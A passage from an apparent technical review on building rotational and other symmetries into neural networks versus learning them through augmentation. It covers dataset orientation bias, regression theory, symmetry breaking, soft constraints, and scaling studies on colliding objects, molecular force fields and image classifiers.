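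On ModelNet40, predictions from orientation alone were right 12.5 percent of the time, compared with 8.9 percent after random rotation, a ratio of 1.41. For three properties of the QM9 molecules, the ratios were only 1.02 to 1.05.

They also constructed a case where the orientation reveals most of the answer. The task was to predict a molecule's dipole moment, a vector that describes how its positive and negative charges are separated, for the roughly 7,000 molecules in the QM7b dataset. Rotating every molecule so that this vector pointed along one fixed axis raised the ratio from 1.03 to 3.54. An unconstrained network's error fell from 0.100 to 0.037 atomic units, while an equivariant network's error stayed at 0.041. The unconstrained network's lead is only about as large as the variation between training runs, but before the alignment that network was far behind.

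This measure has weaknesses too. It gave little signal on MNIST, perhaps because four orientations carry little information about ten digits, and there is no known value of the measure above which equivariance stops helping.

### Opposite results on ModelNet40 and QM9

If a data set is strongly aligned, one might expect rotation-invariant methods to do worse on it. Lawrence and colleagues found this on ModelNet40 but not for most properties in QM9. All the results below are for test data in the original orientations:

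| Method | ModelNet40 accuracy | QM9 heat capacity error (mcal/mol K) | QM9 dipole size error (thousandths of a debye) | QM9 energy gap error (meV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained, no augmentation | 78.1% | 143 | 275 | 181 |
| Unconstrained, rotated training data | 62.0% | 146 | 245 | 172 |
| Average over a few random rotations | 61.9% | 128 | 217 | 166 |
| Equivariant network | 60.1% | 110 | 131 | 151 |

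On ModelNet40, every method that removed the orientation lost at least 16 percentage points of accuracy. The loss depends on the network, since augmentation lowered another transformer's accuracy only from 84.5 to 76.8 percent. Skipping augmentation is no longer an advantage if objects can appear in any orientation. The unaugmented network in the table classified only 16.9 percent of rotated test objects correctly.

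The equivariant network had a lower error than the unaugmented one on seven of the twelve QM9 properties. It was slightly worse at predicting how far the electrons spread out. Its error was about twice as large on four total energies, although those results varied widely between runs. The equivariant network differs from the others in its general design, so its results don't isolate the effect of symmetry. The other three rows are easier to compare with each other because they use the same kind of network.

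The second measure is consistent with the contrast, because an object's orientation predicts its category better than a molecule's orientation predicts its properties. This could explain why equivariance does little harm on QM9, but it doesn't explain why equivariance helps when the test molecules are also aligned.

Lawrence and colleagues suggest that the benefit comes from small neighbourhoods. A carbon atom and the atoms bonded to it can point in many directions even when the molecules themselves are aligned. An equivariant network that processes each neighbourhood separately can learn such a fragment once and recognise it in any orientation. To check whether fragments have less symmetry bias, they repeated the classifier test on three atoms from each molecule, together with their bonded neighbours. The score fell from 98.3 percent for whole molecules to 65.9 percent for fragments. In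 another test, a network predicted how far an input had been turned. Its error was 13.5 degrees for whole molecules and 53.7 degrees for fragments.

These measurements show that the fragments occur in more varied orientations, but not that this variety makes equivariant networks better. ModelNet40 gives reason to doubt that it does, because equivariance hurt performance there even though neighbourhoods of 10 points scored only 55.6 percent, compared with 96.6 percent for all 1,024 points. Local variety may help on both data sets but be outweighed on ModelNet40 by the loss of useful orientation. No experiment has separated the two effects.

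### What a preferred orientation does to regression

In the example with four sensors, a linear model with 10 shared weights had a lower error than one with 40 free weights. Lawrence and colleagues prove that the same formulas hold no matter how uneven the orientations are, as long as there are at least two more examples than weights and the model is trained without a penalty. In this setting, building in the invariance or augmenting with the whole group always helps.

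Averaging a finished model's outputs is riskier. Suppose the correct answer is simply the first of two features, each with variance 1, and the transformation reverses the sign of the second. An invariant model must ignore the second feature. In the data, however, the two features have a correlation of 0.9. With 103 examples and a noise variance of 1, the unconstrained model has an expected error of 2/100, or 0.020, and the invariant model has 1/101, or 0.010. If we train the unconstrained model and then average its outputs over both signs, the error rises to

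$$\frac{1}{100\,(1-0.9^2)} \approx 0.053$$

The two features are so strongly correlated that training can't determine how to divide the weight between them. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 predict almost as well as 1 and 0. Averaging then removes the second feature and leaves the first with a weight of only 0.7. As the correlation approaches 1, the error grows without limit.

When a model has more features than training examples, augmentation can make its predictions worse, even if the correct answer is invariant. Without a regularization penalty, the model fits the noise in its training labels exactly. This does little harm if the model can spread the noise over many features that hardly vary, because those features barely affect new predictions. An invariant model has fewer features over which to spread the noise.

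Lawrence and colleagues simulated a case with 100 examples and 500 features. Of these features, 200 were invariant, and 50 of those each had a strongly correlated partner that was not. As the correlation becomes perfect, their formulas give an error of 1.25 times the noise variance for ordinary training and 2 times for augmentation. Augmentation was also worse in the simulations. The theorem covers only a penalty that shrinks to zero, so a well-chosen penalty might remove the difference.

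Building in invariance can do this kind of harm even when the data are perfectly symmetric. With 100 examples, noise adds about 0.25 times its variance to the error of a model with 500 equally variable features. If only 110 of those features are invariant, an invariant model has barely more features than examples, and noise adds about 10 times its variance.

### Limits on what augmentation can learn

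In *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances*, Shao, Montasser and Blum study how many examples are needed in the worst case. They assume that the labels are yes or no and really are invariant, but they don't assume that all orientations are equally common.

If the model can express a function that is right on the data and on all transformed copies, augmentation reduces the number of examples needed, but it doesn't make full use of the symmetry. Suppose the inputs are the numbers from 1 to 100 and their negatives, and the transformation reverses the sign. Each function the model can express answers "yes" on exactly 50 of the positive numbers and "no" on everything else. If we know that every number in the data has the same answer as its negative, that answer must be "no", because every function answers "no" on the negative numbers. We therefore need no examples. But augmentation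 has to select one of these functions, so it makes many mistakes until it has seen about 25 of the numbers that occur in the data. The optimal algorithm in Shao and colleagues avoids this by also using the invariance of each test input.

Augmentation can do worse than ordinary training if the model can't express a correct invariant function. Suppose the data consist of land birds photographed on land and water birds photographed on water, and the model is so simple that it can use only the background. It can learn either "water means water bird" or the opposite rule, and one original photograph is enough to determine which fits the data. Augmentation adds a copy of each photograph with the other background and the same label. This is a true symmetry, since the background doesn't change the kind of bird. But each bird now appears once on each background, so both rules have the same training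 loss and the choice between them is arbitrary.

Shao and colleagues prove that in such cases an optimal algorithm must distinguish original examples from copies. Ordinary augmentation doesn't make this distinction, and an exactly invariant model can't. But the harm depends on the model's limitations. A network that can recognise the birds themselves doesn't face this choice, and augmentation prepares it for the duck on the lawn. The paper also gives an algorithm that adapts to how invariant the best available function is, without being given this in advance.

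### A symmetric input forces a symmetric output

Symmetric inputs, which cause trouble for canonicalisation, limit every equivariant model, even when the symmetry of the task is exact. Suppose a transformation $h$ leaves the input unchanged, so $hx = x$. Then

$$h f(x) = f(hx) = f(x)$$

so $h$ leaves the output unchanged too. The output always has at least the symmetry of the input. *Finding Symmetry Breaking Order Parameters with Euclidean Neural Networks* (2020) connects this to Curie's principle in physics, by which any asymmetry in an effect must already be present in its causes.

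The paper illustrates the problem by training a network to deform a square into a rectangle. Suppose the square has sides of length 2 and the target is 3 wide and 1 high. A quarter-turn leaves the square unchanged but turns the target into a rectangle 1 wide and 3 high, so an equivariant network can't favor one rectangle over the other. The output that minimizes a squared loss is halfway between them, which is the original square.

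*Artificial Intelligence for Science in Quantum, Atomistic, and Continuum Systems* describes two remedies, and the choice between them depends on why the output is less symmetric. If something outside the input determined the direction, the network needs that information as an extra input. For the rectangle, a line marking the long axis is enough. The 2020 paper shows that the gradient of the loss can be used to identify what kind of extra input is missing, so a program can learn one during training along with the network's weights.

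If both rectangles are equally valid, the better answer is the set containing both. A quarter-turn swaps the two rectangles and leaves the set unchanged, so an equivariant model can produce it. Physicists use the term spontaneous symmetry breaking when a system settles into one of several equivalent outcomes, as when a magnet forms and its atoms line up in one of many equivalent directions. *Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets* (2024) treats the correct function as one that returns the whole set of valid outcomes. Each observation can then break the symmetry even though the function is equivariant. The network can generate the set by running once for each possible extra input, here a horizontal line and a vertical line.

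### Adding the direction of gravity

The same idea can repair a false symmetry. Suppose a ball has a velocity of (3, 4) metres per second and gravity accelerates it by (0, −10) metres per second squared. After one second it has moved by the velocity plus half the acceleration, which is (3, −1) metres. If we turn only the velocity by 90 degrees anticlockwise, to (−4, 3), the ball moves by (−4, −2). An equivariant model would have to predict (1, 3), which is the first answer turned by 90 degrees, so rotation is a false symmetry of this task.

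If gravity is also an input, it turns too and becomes (10, 0). The ball then moves by (−4 + 5, 3), or (1, 3), as equivariance requires. The physical law is symmetric, and it only looked asymmetric because gravity was missing from the inputs.

How much data this saves depends on the symmetry that remains. In three dimensions, rotations about the vertical axis leave gravity unchanged, so the model still treats a throw to the north like a throw to the east. In the plane, only the identity rotation leaves gravity unchanged, so if gravity points the same way in every example, the equivariant model can fit any function of the velocity and the constraint saves no data. An arrow marking the top of the page would likewise let a rotation-invariant network distinguish 6 from 9, but the symmetry would no longer reduce the data it needs to learn upright digits.

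### Soft constraints

If a symmetry is only approximate, the model can favour symmetric solutions without requiring them. Suppose two sensors are supposed to be interchangeable, but one is a little more sensitive, so the correct weights are 1.0 and 1.2. An invariant model must use the same weight for both. The best choice is 1.1, which leaves an error of $0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.02$ if the readings are independent with variance 1. With a noise variance of 1 and $n$ examples, the expected errors are

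$$E_{\text{equal}} = 0.02 + \frac{1.02}{n-2}, \qquad E_{\text{free}} = \frac{2}{n-3}$$

A simple soft constraint is to fit both weights freely and then move each of them halfway towards their average:

| Examples | Equal weights | Free weights | Difference halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.068 |
| 53 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.030 |
| 203 | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.011 |

Imposing the slightly false symmetry helps with fewer than 53 examples and hurts with more. The compromise does better than both alternatives at 53 examples and is close to the better of the two elsewhere. A penalty on the difference between the weights has a similar effect, and one can choose its strength by testing on held-out data. One can do the same in a network by penalizing the part of the model that isn't equivariant. This relaxation is meant to improve the final model, whereas methods that relax the constraint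 only to make training easier restore exact equivariance at the end.

### Learning how much symmetry to use

Other methods learn from the data which transformations to use. Augerino, cited by Lawrence and colleagues, learns the distribution of transformations for augmentation. It could learn small rotations for digits and rotations by any angle for aerial photographs. Later methods choose a different distribution for each input.

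Lawrence and colleagues also tried using their orientation classifier to limit augmentation, turning a digit only to orientations that the classifier rated at least 45 percent likely to be original. They tested this with 1,000 digits that were all upright, all randomly turned, or turned only if they were a 3, 4 or 5. In each case, accuracy was close to that of either no augmentation or full augmentation, whichever was better. This was a small experiment on an easy task.

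A model can also learn a symmetry bias instead of discarding it. *SESaMo* (2025) does this for normalising flows, networks that turn simple random numbers into samples from a complicated distribution. If the distribution has two mirror-image peaks, the model learns the shape of one and produces the other by reflection. An adjustable number $b$ determines how often it reflects. At $b = \ln 0.5$ both peaks are equally likely, and training can move $b$ from this value if one peak is more common in the data.

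### Bounds on the best amount of symmetry

The sensor example has a general counterpart. Petrache and Trivedi, in *Approximation-Generalization Trade-offs under (Approximate) Group Equivariance*, derive an upper bound on the error for models that respect only a share $\lambda$ of a group's transformations. If a model is invariant to half-turns but not quarter-turns, for example, it respects two of the four rotations, so $\lambda = 1/2$. For a finite group and enough data, the part of the bound that depends on $\lambda$ is

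$$\big(C\lambda^{1/d_G}\big)^2 + \frac{C_1}{\sqrt{n\lambda}}$$

where $d_G$ describes the dimension of the group, and $C$ and $C_1$ are constants that depend on the task. The first term is the approximation error, which grows because a more symmetric model can express fewer functions. The second is the generalisation error, which falls because each example counts for more. If $d_G$ and both constants equal 1, the sum is smallest at $\lambda \approx 0.23$ with 100 examples and at $\lambda \approx 0.09$ with 10,000. As in the sensor example, the best amount of symmetry falls as the data grow.

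A different version of the bound allows the model to deviate from each symmetry by up to $\varepsilon$. This adds $2\varepsilon$ to the generalisation error but reduces the approximation error. The transformations under which the model is invariant to within $\varepsilon$ need not form a group, so this version also covers digits that can be tilted by 20 degrees but not turned upside down.

Petrache and Trivedi conclude that the best model is the one whose symmetry matches that of the data. Their final bound doesn't quite support this. Its approximation term depends on how steeply the correct answer can change, not on how far it departs from symmetry, so the bound can be smallest at partial symmetry even when the task is perfectly symmetric. An earlier step in the proof measures that departure, but the final bound replaces it with a worst case. Petrache and Trivedi acknowledge that the optimal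 value is not sharp and that tighter bounds for specific tasks would be more informative. Their theory also excludes the group of all reorderings, which is too complex for their measure of dimension.

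## Which approach does better as data, model size and compute grow?

The benefit of building in a symmetry shrinks as the data grow if the symmetry is only approximate. For exact symmetries, the evidence is mixed. Two studies, one on colliding objects and one on molecules, trained many networks of different sizes and found that equivariant ones did better throughout the range tested, but their results differ on whether the advantage grows with scale. On photographs, the advantage shrinks as the number of training images rises, and it reverses after pre-training on a large collection.

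### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument for leaving symmetry to be learned is in Sutton's (2019) short essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which looks back on 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that exploit computation are the most effective in the long run, by a large margin. Sutton argues that building in human knowledge helps in the short term, but computation keeps getting cheaper, and far more of it becomes available over slightly more time than a typical research project takes. In a passage that *The bitter lesson of AI research* reproduces, he lists symmetries, along with space and objects, among the things we should not build in, because "their complexity is endless".

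The argument for augmentation is that a large network with enough data will learn a symmetry as far as it is useful, while an equivariant network keeps its slower operations and any mistake in the symmetry its designers assumed. Many designers of molecular models have moved from built-in equivariance to transformers trained on augmented data. Santos-Escriche and colleagues describe this shift and give the protein model AlphaFold 3 as the most notable case.

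The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton that we should count everything a solution requires, not only its computation. He thinks human ingenuity is still necessary but has moved to other parts of the work, such as designing special hardware. Sutton is unsure how far the lesson extends. In a 2025 interview that Rogers (2026) quotes, he said language models use massive computation but are also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge.

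Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2025) set out the opposing case in *Does equivariance matter at scale?* Training narrows down a set of possible functions. An unconstrained network starts with nearly all functions and has to use some of its training to rule out those that break the symmetry. An equivariant network starts without them and can use all its training on the rest of the problem. This advantage can persist even with plentiful data, because both networks still have a limited number of training steps. Sutton's point about endless complexity also fits a vague concept such as "object" better than the rotation of a molecule, which a short formula describes exactly.

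In practice, both sides build in some symmetries. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many transformed copies of a structure a network would need to learn each symmetry, if the copies must lie within about 0.1 ångström of one another. For rotations, an atom 4 ångströms from the centre can lie anywhere on a sphere, which gives $4\pi \times 4^2 / 0.1^2$, or about 20,000 copies. Large data sets can supply that many, partly because similar groups of atoms occur in different orientations. Learning that the order of 30 neighbouring atoms doesn't matter would take $30!$ copies, about $2.7 \times 10^{32}$, so nearly all modern networks for this task build in invariance to order. These include the "unconstrained" networks in the two main studies below, where the dispute is about rotations.

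### A constant lead or a growing one

Researchers compare models at different scales by fitting a power law to the test loss:

$$L(C) = \frac{F}{C^{\gamma}}$$

$C$ is the amount of computation used in training, usually counted in arithmetic operations. The exponent $\gamma$ determines how fast the loss falls as $C$ grows, and $F$ sets its overall level.

A better architecture can lower $F$ or raise $\gamma$. Suppose an unconstrained model has $F = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.25$, and an equivariant one has $F = 0.5$ and the same $\gamma$. The equivariant model then has half the loss at any given amount of compute, and the unconstrained model needs $2^{1/0.25} = 16$ times as much compute to match it. If instead both have $F = 1$ but the equivariant model has $\gamma = 0.30$, the unconstrained model's loss is $C^{0.05}$ times the equivariant model's. This ratio grows by 12 percent with every tenfold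 increase in compute, without limit.

In the theory of kernel methods, invariance to a finite group changes only the constant factor, while invariance to a continuous group also changes the exponent. For neural networks, researchers have usually expected architecture to affect only $F$. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) reports exceptions in language models, where changes unrelated to symmetry, such as repeating layers more often as training proceeds, raised the exponent.

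### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Image recognition is the usual example in this debate. Convolutional networks have shift equivariance largely built in. A vision transformer lets every patch of the image exchange information with every other patch, so it has to learn more about how images are arranged.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) introduced the vision transformer and compared it with ResNets, the standard convolutional networks of the time. When both were pre-trained on a very large collection of images, the transformers reached the same accuracy with a quarter to a half of the compute. Hybrids that put a convolutional network in front of a transformer did slightly better than pure transformers at small compute budgets, but this advantage disappeared in larger models. Sutton's argument predicts both results.

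Later comparisons were less one-sided. *Early Convolutions Help Transformers See Better* (2021) gave all models the same training schedule and found the old ResNets surprisingly competitive. Pre-training on more images still helped transformers more than convolutional networks, but the best model was a transformer whose first layers were convolutions.

Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, then gave a convolutional network from 2021, NFNet, a compute budget similar to those of the best transformers. They pre-trained it on about four billion labelled images and fine-tuned it on ImageNet:

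| Model | Type | ImageNet accuracy | Estimated pre-training time (TPU-v4 core hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 90.3% | 110,000 |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 90.2% | 120,000 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 90.3% | 130,000 |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 90.45% | 280,000 |

Which model takes fewer core hours depends on the hardware. On the previous generation of the same chip, Smith and colleagues estimate that NFNet would take 250,000 core hours, more than the 210,000 for ViT-g/14. They conclude that there is no strong evidence that pre-trained transformers beat pre-trained convolutional networks in a fair comparison.

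Results from 2026 are still mixed. For three-dimensional medical scans, *nnFoundation* (2026) reports that transformers improved substantially when they grew from 205 to 674 million parameters, while convolutional networks did not consistently improve when they grew from 102 to 696 million. For detecting changes in satellite images, *NeXt2Former-CD* (2026) found a convolutional network more accurate than transformers from the same family of pre-trained models, with an overlap score of 0.852 against 0.833 for the best transformer. *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification* (2026) found almost no difference between the two architectures on microscope images of cells, with accuracies of 88 and 87.8 percent when trained from scratch and no significant difference after pre-training.

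How a model was pre-trained often matters more than its type. In *Technical Report for the ICRA 2026 GOOSE 2D Fine-Grained Semantic Segmentation Challenge* (2026), a transformer with 840 million parameters, pre-trained on unlabelled images, scored 74.7 percent at labelling outdoor scenes, while another with 3 billion parameters, pre-trained on labelled images, scored 66.1 percent.

Comparisons between convolutional networks and vision transformers are weak evidence about symmetry because the two designs differ in many ways. Convolutional networks are only approximately shift-invariant, and they also assume that nearby pixels matter most. Vision transformers apply the same weights to every patch, so they have part of the same symmetry built in, and after training they can be more shift-equivariant than convolutional networks.

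### Colliding objects and a steady factor of two

Brehmer and colleagues designed a cleaner test. Each example is a simulated scene in which 3 to 10 rigid objects move under gravity and collide. The network receives the objects' surfaces, divided into triangles, at two moments and predicts the position of every corner at a third. Shifting, rotating or reflecting the scene transforms the correct positions in the same way, as long as gravity is transformed too. The data set has 400,000 sequences of 96 time steps each, and an average scene has 5,470 triangles.

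"Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?" compares an ordinary transformer with the Geometric Algebra Transformer, which has the same overall design but is equivariant. The equivariant network stores part of its information in blocks of 16 numbers that can represent positions, directions and rotations. Both networks ignore the order of the triangles that make up each object and move each object as a rigid whole.

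The training budgets ranged from $10^{16}$ to $10^{19}$ operations, with practically unlimited fresh data. At each budget, they trained models of several sizes. The best achievable losses followed

$$L_{\text{unconstrained}} = \frac{1.03}{C^{0.268}}, \qquad L_{\text{equivariant}} = \frac{0.14}{C^{0.236}}$$

The equivariant model had about half the unconstrained model's loss at every budget. Because the loss is a squared distance, its typical error was about 30 percent smaller. The unconstrained model would need about 13 times as much compute to halve its loss.

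By these formulas, the ratio between the losses falls slightly, from 2.3 at the smallest budget to 1.8 at the largest, and the curves would cross near $10^{27}$ operations. This crossing point is unreliable because the 95 percent confidence intervals for the exponents, 0.213 to 0.284 and 0.212 to 0.267, overlap almost completely, so the data are also consistent with a constant ratio. The largest budget was also a million times smaller than the roughly $10^{25}$ operations used for the largest language models of 2024.

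The best way to divide extra compute between model size and data also differs for the two networks. With ten times the compute, the best unconstrained model has twice as many parameters and trains on five times as much data, while the best equivariant model has nearly five times as many parameters and trains on twice as much data. A comparison at one fixed model size could therefore favour either network.

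These budgets count idealised operations rather than training time. In the experiments, two models with the same count could differ by up to a factor of ten in training time, and the equivariant network used the hardware poorly because it ran many small operations. If it were ten times slower, most of its 13-fold advantage would disappear. Brehmer and colleagues argue that better software could remove this difference in speed, but they leave open which network is more efficient in practice.

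### Why augmentation does nothing in a single pass

In a second experiment, Brehmer and colleagues fixed the compute at $10^{18}$ operations and varied the number of distinct training examples by a factor of 100,000, so smaller data sets were repeated more often. The unconstrained network fell far behind the equivariant one on small data sets. With augmentation it caught up, provided that it made enough passes through the data, which meant thousands on the small sets. When there was enough data to train on each example only once, augmentation made no difference, and the equivariant network kept its lead.

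To see why, suppose the scanner from the earlier examples produces the four images with one black pixel equally often. If we turn each image at random before training, the four images are still equally common, so a network that sees each example only once can't benefit from the turning.

On the second pass, however, a network without augmentation trains on exactly the same images again and can memorise them. With random turns, three quarters of the images appear in a different orientation from the first pass, so the network has trained on two members of the same orbit with the same label. Augmentation can also help in a single pass if the data have a preferred orientation, because it adds orientations that are rare or missing.

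A program could also put several rotated copies of each example into the same training step. This makes the gradient less noisy, but each copy takes as much compute to process as a new example, which usually adds a new orbit as well. When new data are plentiful, the compute is better used on new examples than on copies.

When training makes a single pass over the data, the equivariant network keeps its lead because each step changes its predictions for a whole orbit. With many passes over a small data set, both networks eventually run out of new scenes to learn from, which probably explains why their losses end up equal.

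### Molecules and a widening gap

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the lead grows. They trained networks to predict the energies of molecules and the forces on their atoms, using 34 million molecules from the OpenMol collection and showing each one only once. All four networks pass messages between nearby atoms. One is unconstrained and works directly with the positions of neighbours relative to each atom. The other three respect rotations exactly but carry different kinds of geometric information:

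| Network | Geometric information | Compute exponent | Extra compute needed to halve the loss | Parameters in largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Relative positions | 0.14 | 132 times | 79 million |
| EGNN | Vectors | 0.17 | 55 times | 63 million |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.26 | 15 times | 8.3 million |
| eSEN | Tensors of degree 2 and higher | 0.40 | 5.6 times | 3.7 million |

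According to the fitted curves, the unconstrained network's loss was 1.3 times that of eSEN at $10^{15}$ operations and 4.4 times at $10^{17}$. When Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured training time in hours on identical graphics processors, the slopes still improved from the unconstrained network to the low-order and then the high-order equivariant ones, so the result doesn't depend on using idealised operation counts. The gap between the unconstrained network and eSEN also persisted on a more varied set of four million structures, which included metal complexes and parts of biological molecules.

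They then tried several ways to improve the unconstrained network. To test augmentation, they trained it on 1 percent of the molecules for 100 passes. Without augmentation, the network eventually overfitted and its loss stopped following the power law. With random rotations, the exponent returned to about 0.14 and the loss was almost the same as after a single pass through all 34 million molecules. Augmentation therefore worked about as well as fresh data, as in the rigid-body study. But fresh data had not closed the gap to eSEN, so augmentation didn't either, and the gap kept growing.

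Next, they added a symmetry loss, which penalises errors on five rotated copies of each molecule and so is essentially augmentation with several copies per step. The network's loss then fell slightly faster with more data, but the compute exponent stayed at 0.14. Processing six versions of every molecule takes six times the computation, which at that exponent raises the loss for a given amount of compute by nearly 30 percent. TransIP uses a different penalty, which trains the network's internal description of a molecule to rotate predictably, so the experiment doesn't rule out gains from that method.

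Averaging the finished network's predictions over rotations helped only a little. The benefit levelled off by about 32 rotations, and the exponent for model size did not change. Averaging removes the part of the error that varies with orientation, so most of the error must not have varied with orientation.

### Symmetry alone does not explain the exponents

EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN are all exactly symmetric under rotation, yet their exponents range from 0.17 to 0.40, so most of the spread in the table is between networks with the same symmetry. Raising eSEN's highest tensor degree from 2 to 4 also raised its exponent. How well a network can represent directions and angles seems to matter at least as much as whether it is equivariant. EGNN is probably the closest match to the unconstrained network, since both handle one pair of atoms at a time, and its exponent is only slightly higher, at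 0.17 compared with 0.14.

Theory also predicts a small effect. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) gives a bound in which the exponent for model size is inversely proportional to the dimension of the problem. The OpenMol molecules have about 27 atoms on average, or 81 coordinates. All four networks already ignore shifts, which leaves 78 dimensions, and ignoring rotations removes another three. The exponent should therefore rise by 4 percent, from the 0.28 measured for the non-equivariant network to 0.29, but the equivariant networks had measured exponents of 0.39, 0.52 and 0.82. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh make the same point about dimensions and call for a theory that can explain the difference.

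Their unconstrained network may also have been a weak baseline. They tried an ordinary transformer too, but its training stalled early. Bigi and colleagues had more success with PET, an unconstrained network that runs a transformer within each atom's neighbourhood. On the SPICE collection of molecules, a version with 190 million parameters had lower energy errors than eSEN on all seven parts of the test set and lower force errors on five. It needed three times as many passes through the data, but each pass took less compute, and they estimate that the total was similar. They didn't measure scaling exponents, so eSEN could still do better than PET with more compute.

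### Slopes on smaller data sets

NequIP, an equivariant network for atomic forces published by Batzner and colleagues in 2022, provided early evidence that equivariance changes how quickly a model improves with more data. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh cite this result as consistent with the larger data exponents they found for equivariant networks, but note that the NequIP experiments varied only the amount of data, not model size or compute.

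Gerhartz and colleagues made a closer comparison in 2025 on QM9, a dataset of small molecules. Their local canonicalisation gives each atom its own axes. Replacing these with one random set shared by all atoms turns the network into an unconstrained one with augmentation and leaves everything else the same, including the training settings. They trained both versions on varying fractions of the data to predict the size of the dipole moment and the energy of the lowest empty electron orbital.

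For both properties, the error of the equivariant version fell faster as the data grew. But with little data, the augmented version was sometimes more accurate, contrary to the common belief that built-in symmetry matters most when data are scarce. Gerhartz and colleagues mention earlier work that found the same pattern with a different network and data set, but they don't explain it. The equivariant version may do worse with few examples because it must also learn how to choose each atom's axes, which other ways of building in the symmetry don't require.

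### Why the two scaling studies disagree

Both studies also fitted a more detailed formula, which separates the number of parameters $N$ from the amount of training data $D$:

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The first term is the error from the limited size of the model, and the second is the error from limited training. If the compute is proportional to $N \times D$ and we divide it in the best way, the compute exponent is

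$$\gamma = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}$$

A small value of either $\alpha$ or $\beta$ therefore keeps $\gamma$ small.

| Task and network | Model-size exponent $\alpha$ | Data exponent $\beta$ | Compute exponent $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid bodies, unconstrained | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Rigid bodies, equivariant | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| Molecules, unconstrained | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
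| Molecules, eSEN | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.39 |

In both studies, the equivariant network had a much larger data exponent, but the results for model size differed. For rigid bodies, the equivariant network gained less from extra parameters, which cancelled its advantage in data. For molecules, it gained more from both extra data and extra parameters.

Differences between the tasks may explain part of this. Brehmer and colleagues suggest that their equivariant network can represent free flight and gravity with very few parameters, so even small models do well. Further progress depends on detecting collisions precisely, and the network needs many ordinary features to do that, much as an unconstrained network does. Collision forces are also nearly discontinuous. Predicting molecular energies and forces involves no comparable step.

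The choice of networks also matters. Brehmer and colleagues compared two transformers with similar designs. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh compared four networks that differ in depth, in how many atoms contribute to a message and in how they process geometry. They tuned the learning rate and batch size for three of the networks, but took the settings for the fourth, eSEN, from earlier work because of the compute it requires.

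The two studies also count compute differently. Brehmer and colleagues derived their count from the size of the networks' linear layers, at 6 operations per parameter per token for the ordinary transformer and about 61 for the equivariant one. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured each network's operations and checked the result against training time. The losses differ too, since the rigid-body loss is a squared distance, while the formula for the molecular loss adds up unsquared errors. Squaring an error doubles its exponent, so an exponent of 0.27 for the squared loss and 0.14 for the unsquared one could describe equally fast progress. The difference in losses doesn't affect comparisons within a study.

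### Photographs, where the lead shrinks

As of late 2026, no one appears to have repeated either study on its own task. The closest new evidence concerns images. In *Benefit of Structured Representations*, Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026) built a version of the modern convolutional network ConvNeXt that is equivariant to quarter-turns. They trained it and the standard ConvNeXt from scratch on nine datasets of 3,300 to 262,000 images, including pets, aircraft, food and tissue samples.

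The equivariant version was more accurate on all nine, by 10.3 percentage points on average. The lead fell by 9.7 points for every tenfold increase in the number of images, and the fitted line reaches zero at about 267,000 images. A similar comparison between two transformers gave an average lead of 10.5 points, but the trend was weaker and not statistically significant.

After pre-training on ImageNet and fine-tuning on each collection, the ordinary ConvNeXt was ahead by 2.8 points on average. Pre-training helped it most on the collections where equivariance had also helped most, which suggests that pre-training and equivariance supply some of the same knowledge.

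The break-even point is uncertain. Hölzl and colleagues compared different collections instead of increasingly large samples from one, so the subject and number of classes change along with the number of images. The lead was largest on aircraft, at 27.9 points, and without that collection it falls by only 6.2 points for each tenfold increase in images. The lead was smallest on tissue samples, at 1.9 points, but this collection, the largest, also involves a much simpler yes-or-no decision.

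The two versions also differ in capacity. Their layers are equally wide, but the equivariant version shares its weights between orientations and has 8.4 million parameters instead of 50.3 million. It also needs 38 percent fewer operations per image. With a large pre-training set, the ordinary network may do better because it can store more, and a larger equivariant network with the same compute might catch up. Brehmer and colleagues and Ngo and Ravanbakhsh avoided this problem by comparing models at equal compute. Needing fewer operations did not make the equivariant ConvNeXt faster. It initially made predictions at less than half the speed of the ordinary version, and after careful optimisation both versions ran at about 2,400 images per second.

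The most accurate equivariant version was not invariant. After a quarter-turn of the image, it changed its answer 31 percent of the time, almost as often as the ordinary network. Its last layer receives the features for all four orientations separately and can weight them differently, so it can still use the fact that most photographs are upright. A strictly invariant version was 5.0 points less accurate, but still 5.3 points more accurate than the ordinary network. Training the ordinary network on quarter-turned copies lowered its accuracy by 7.7 points. On these mostly upright images, the gain came from sharing what the inner layers learn across orientations, and making the final answer ignore orientation reduced that gain.

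## What do working systems in chemistry, biology and medicine do?

AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules, learns rotation symmetry from augmented data, whereas AlphaFold 2 had it built in. Several models of atomic energies and forces also learn it, and the remaining symmetry errors barely affect most of the properties researchers have checked. These errors matter more in long simulations, where a small false force can act in the same direction for thousands of steps. In fetal MRI, where training scans are few and differ from clinical ones, a system with built-in symmetry did much better than the same system without it.

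### From AlphaFold 2 to AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 2 treats each amino acid in a protein as a small rigid body with its own position and axes. The part of the network that arranges these bodies in space uses positions relative to those axes, so rotating the whole protein doesn't affect its calculations. This resembles the local canonicalisation that Gerhartz and colleagues use for molecules.

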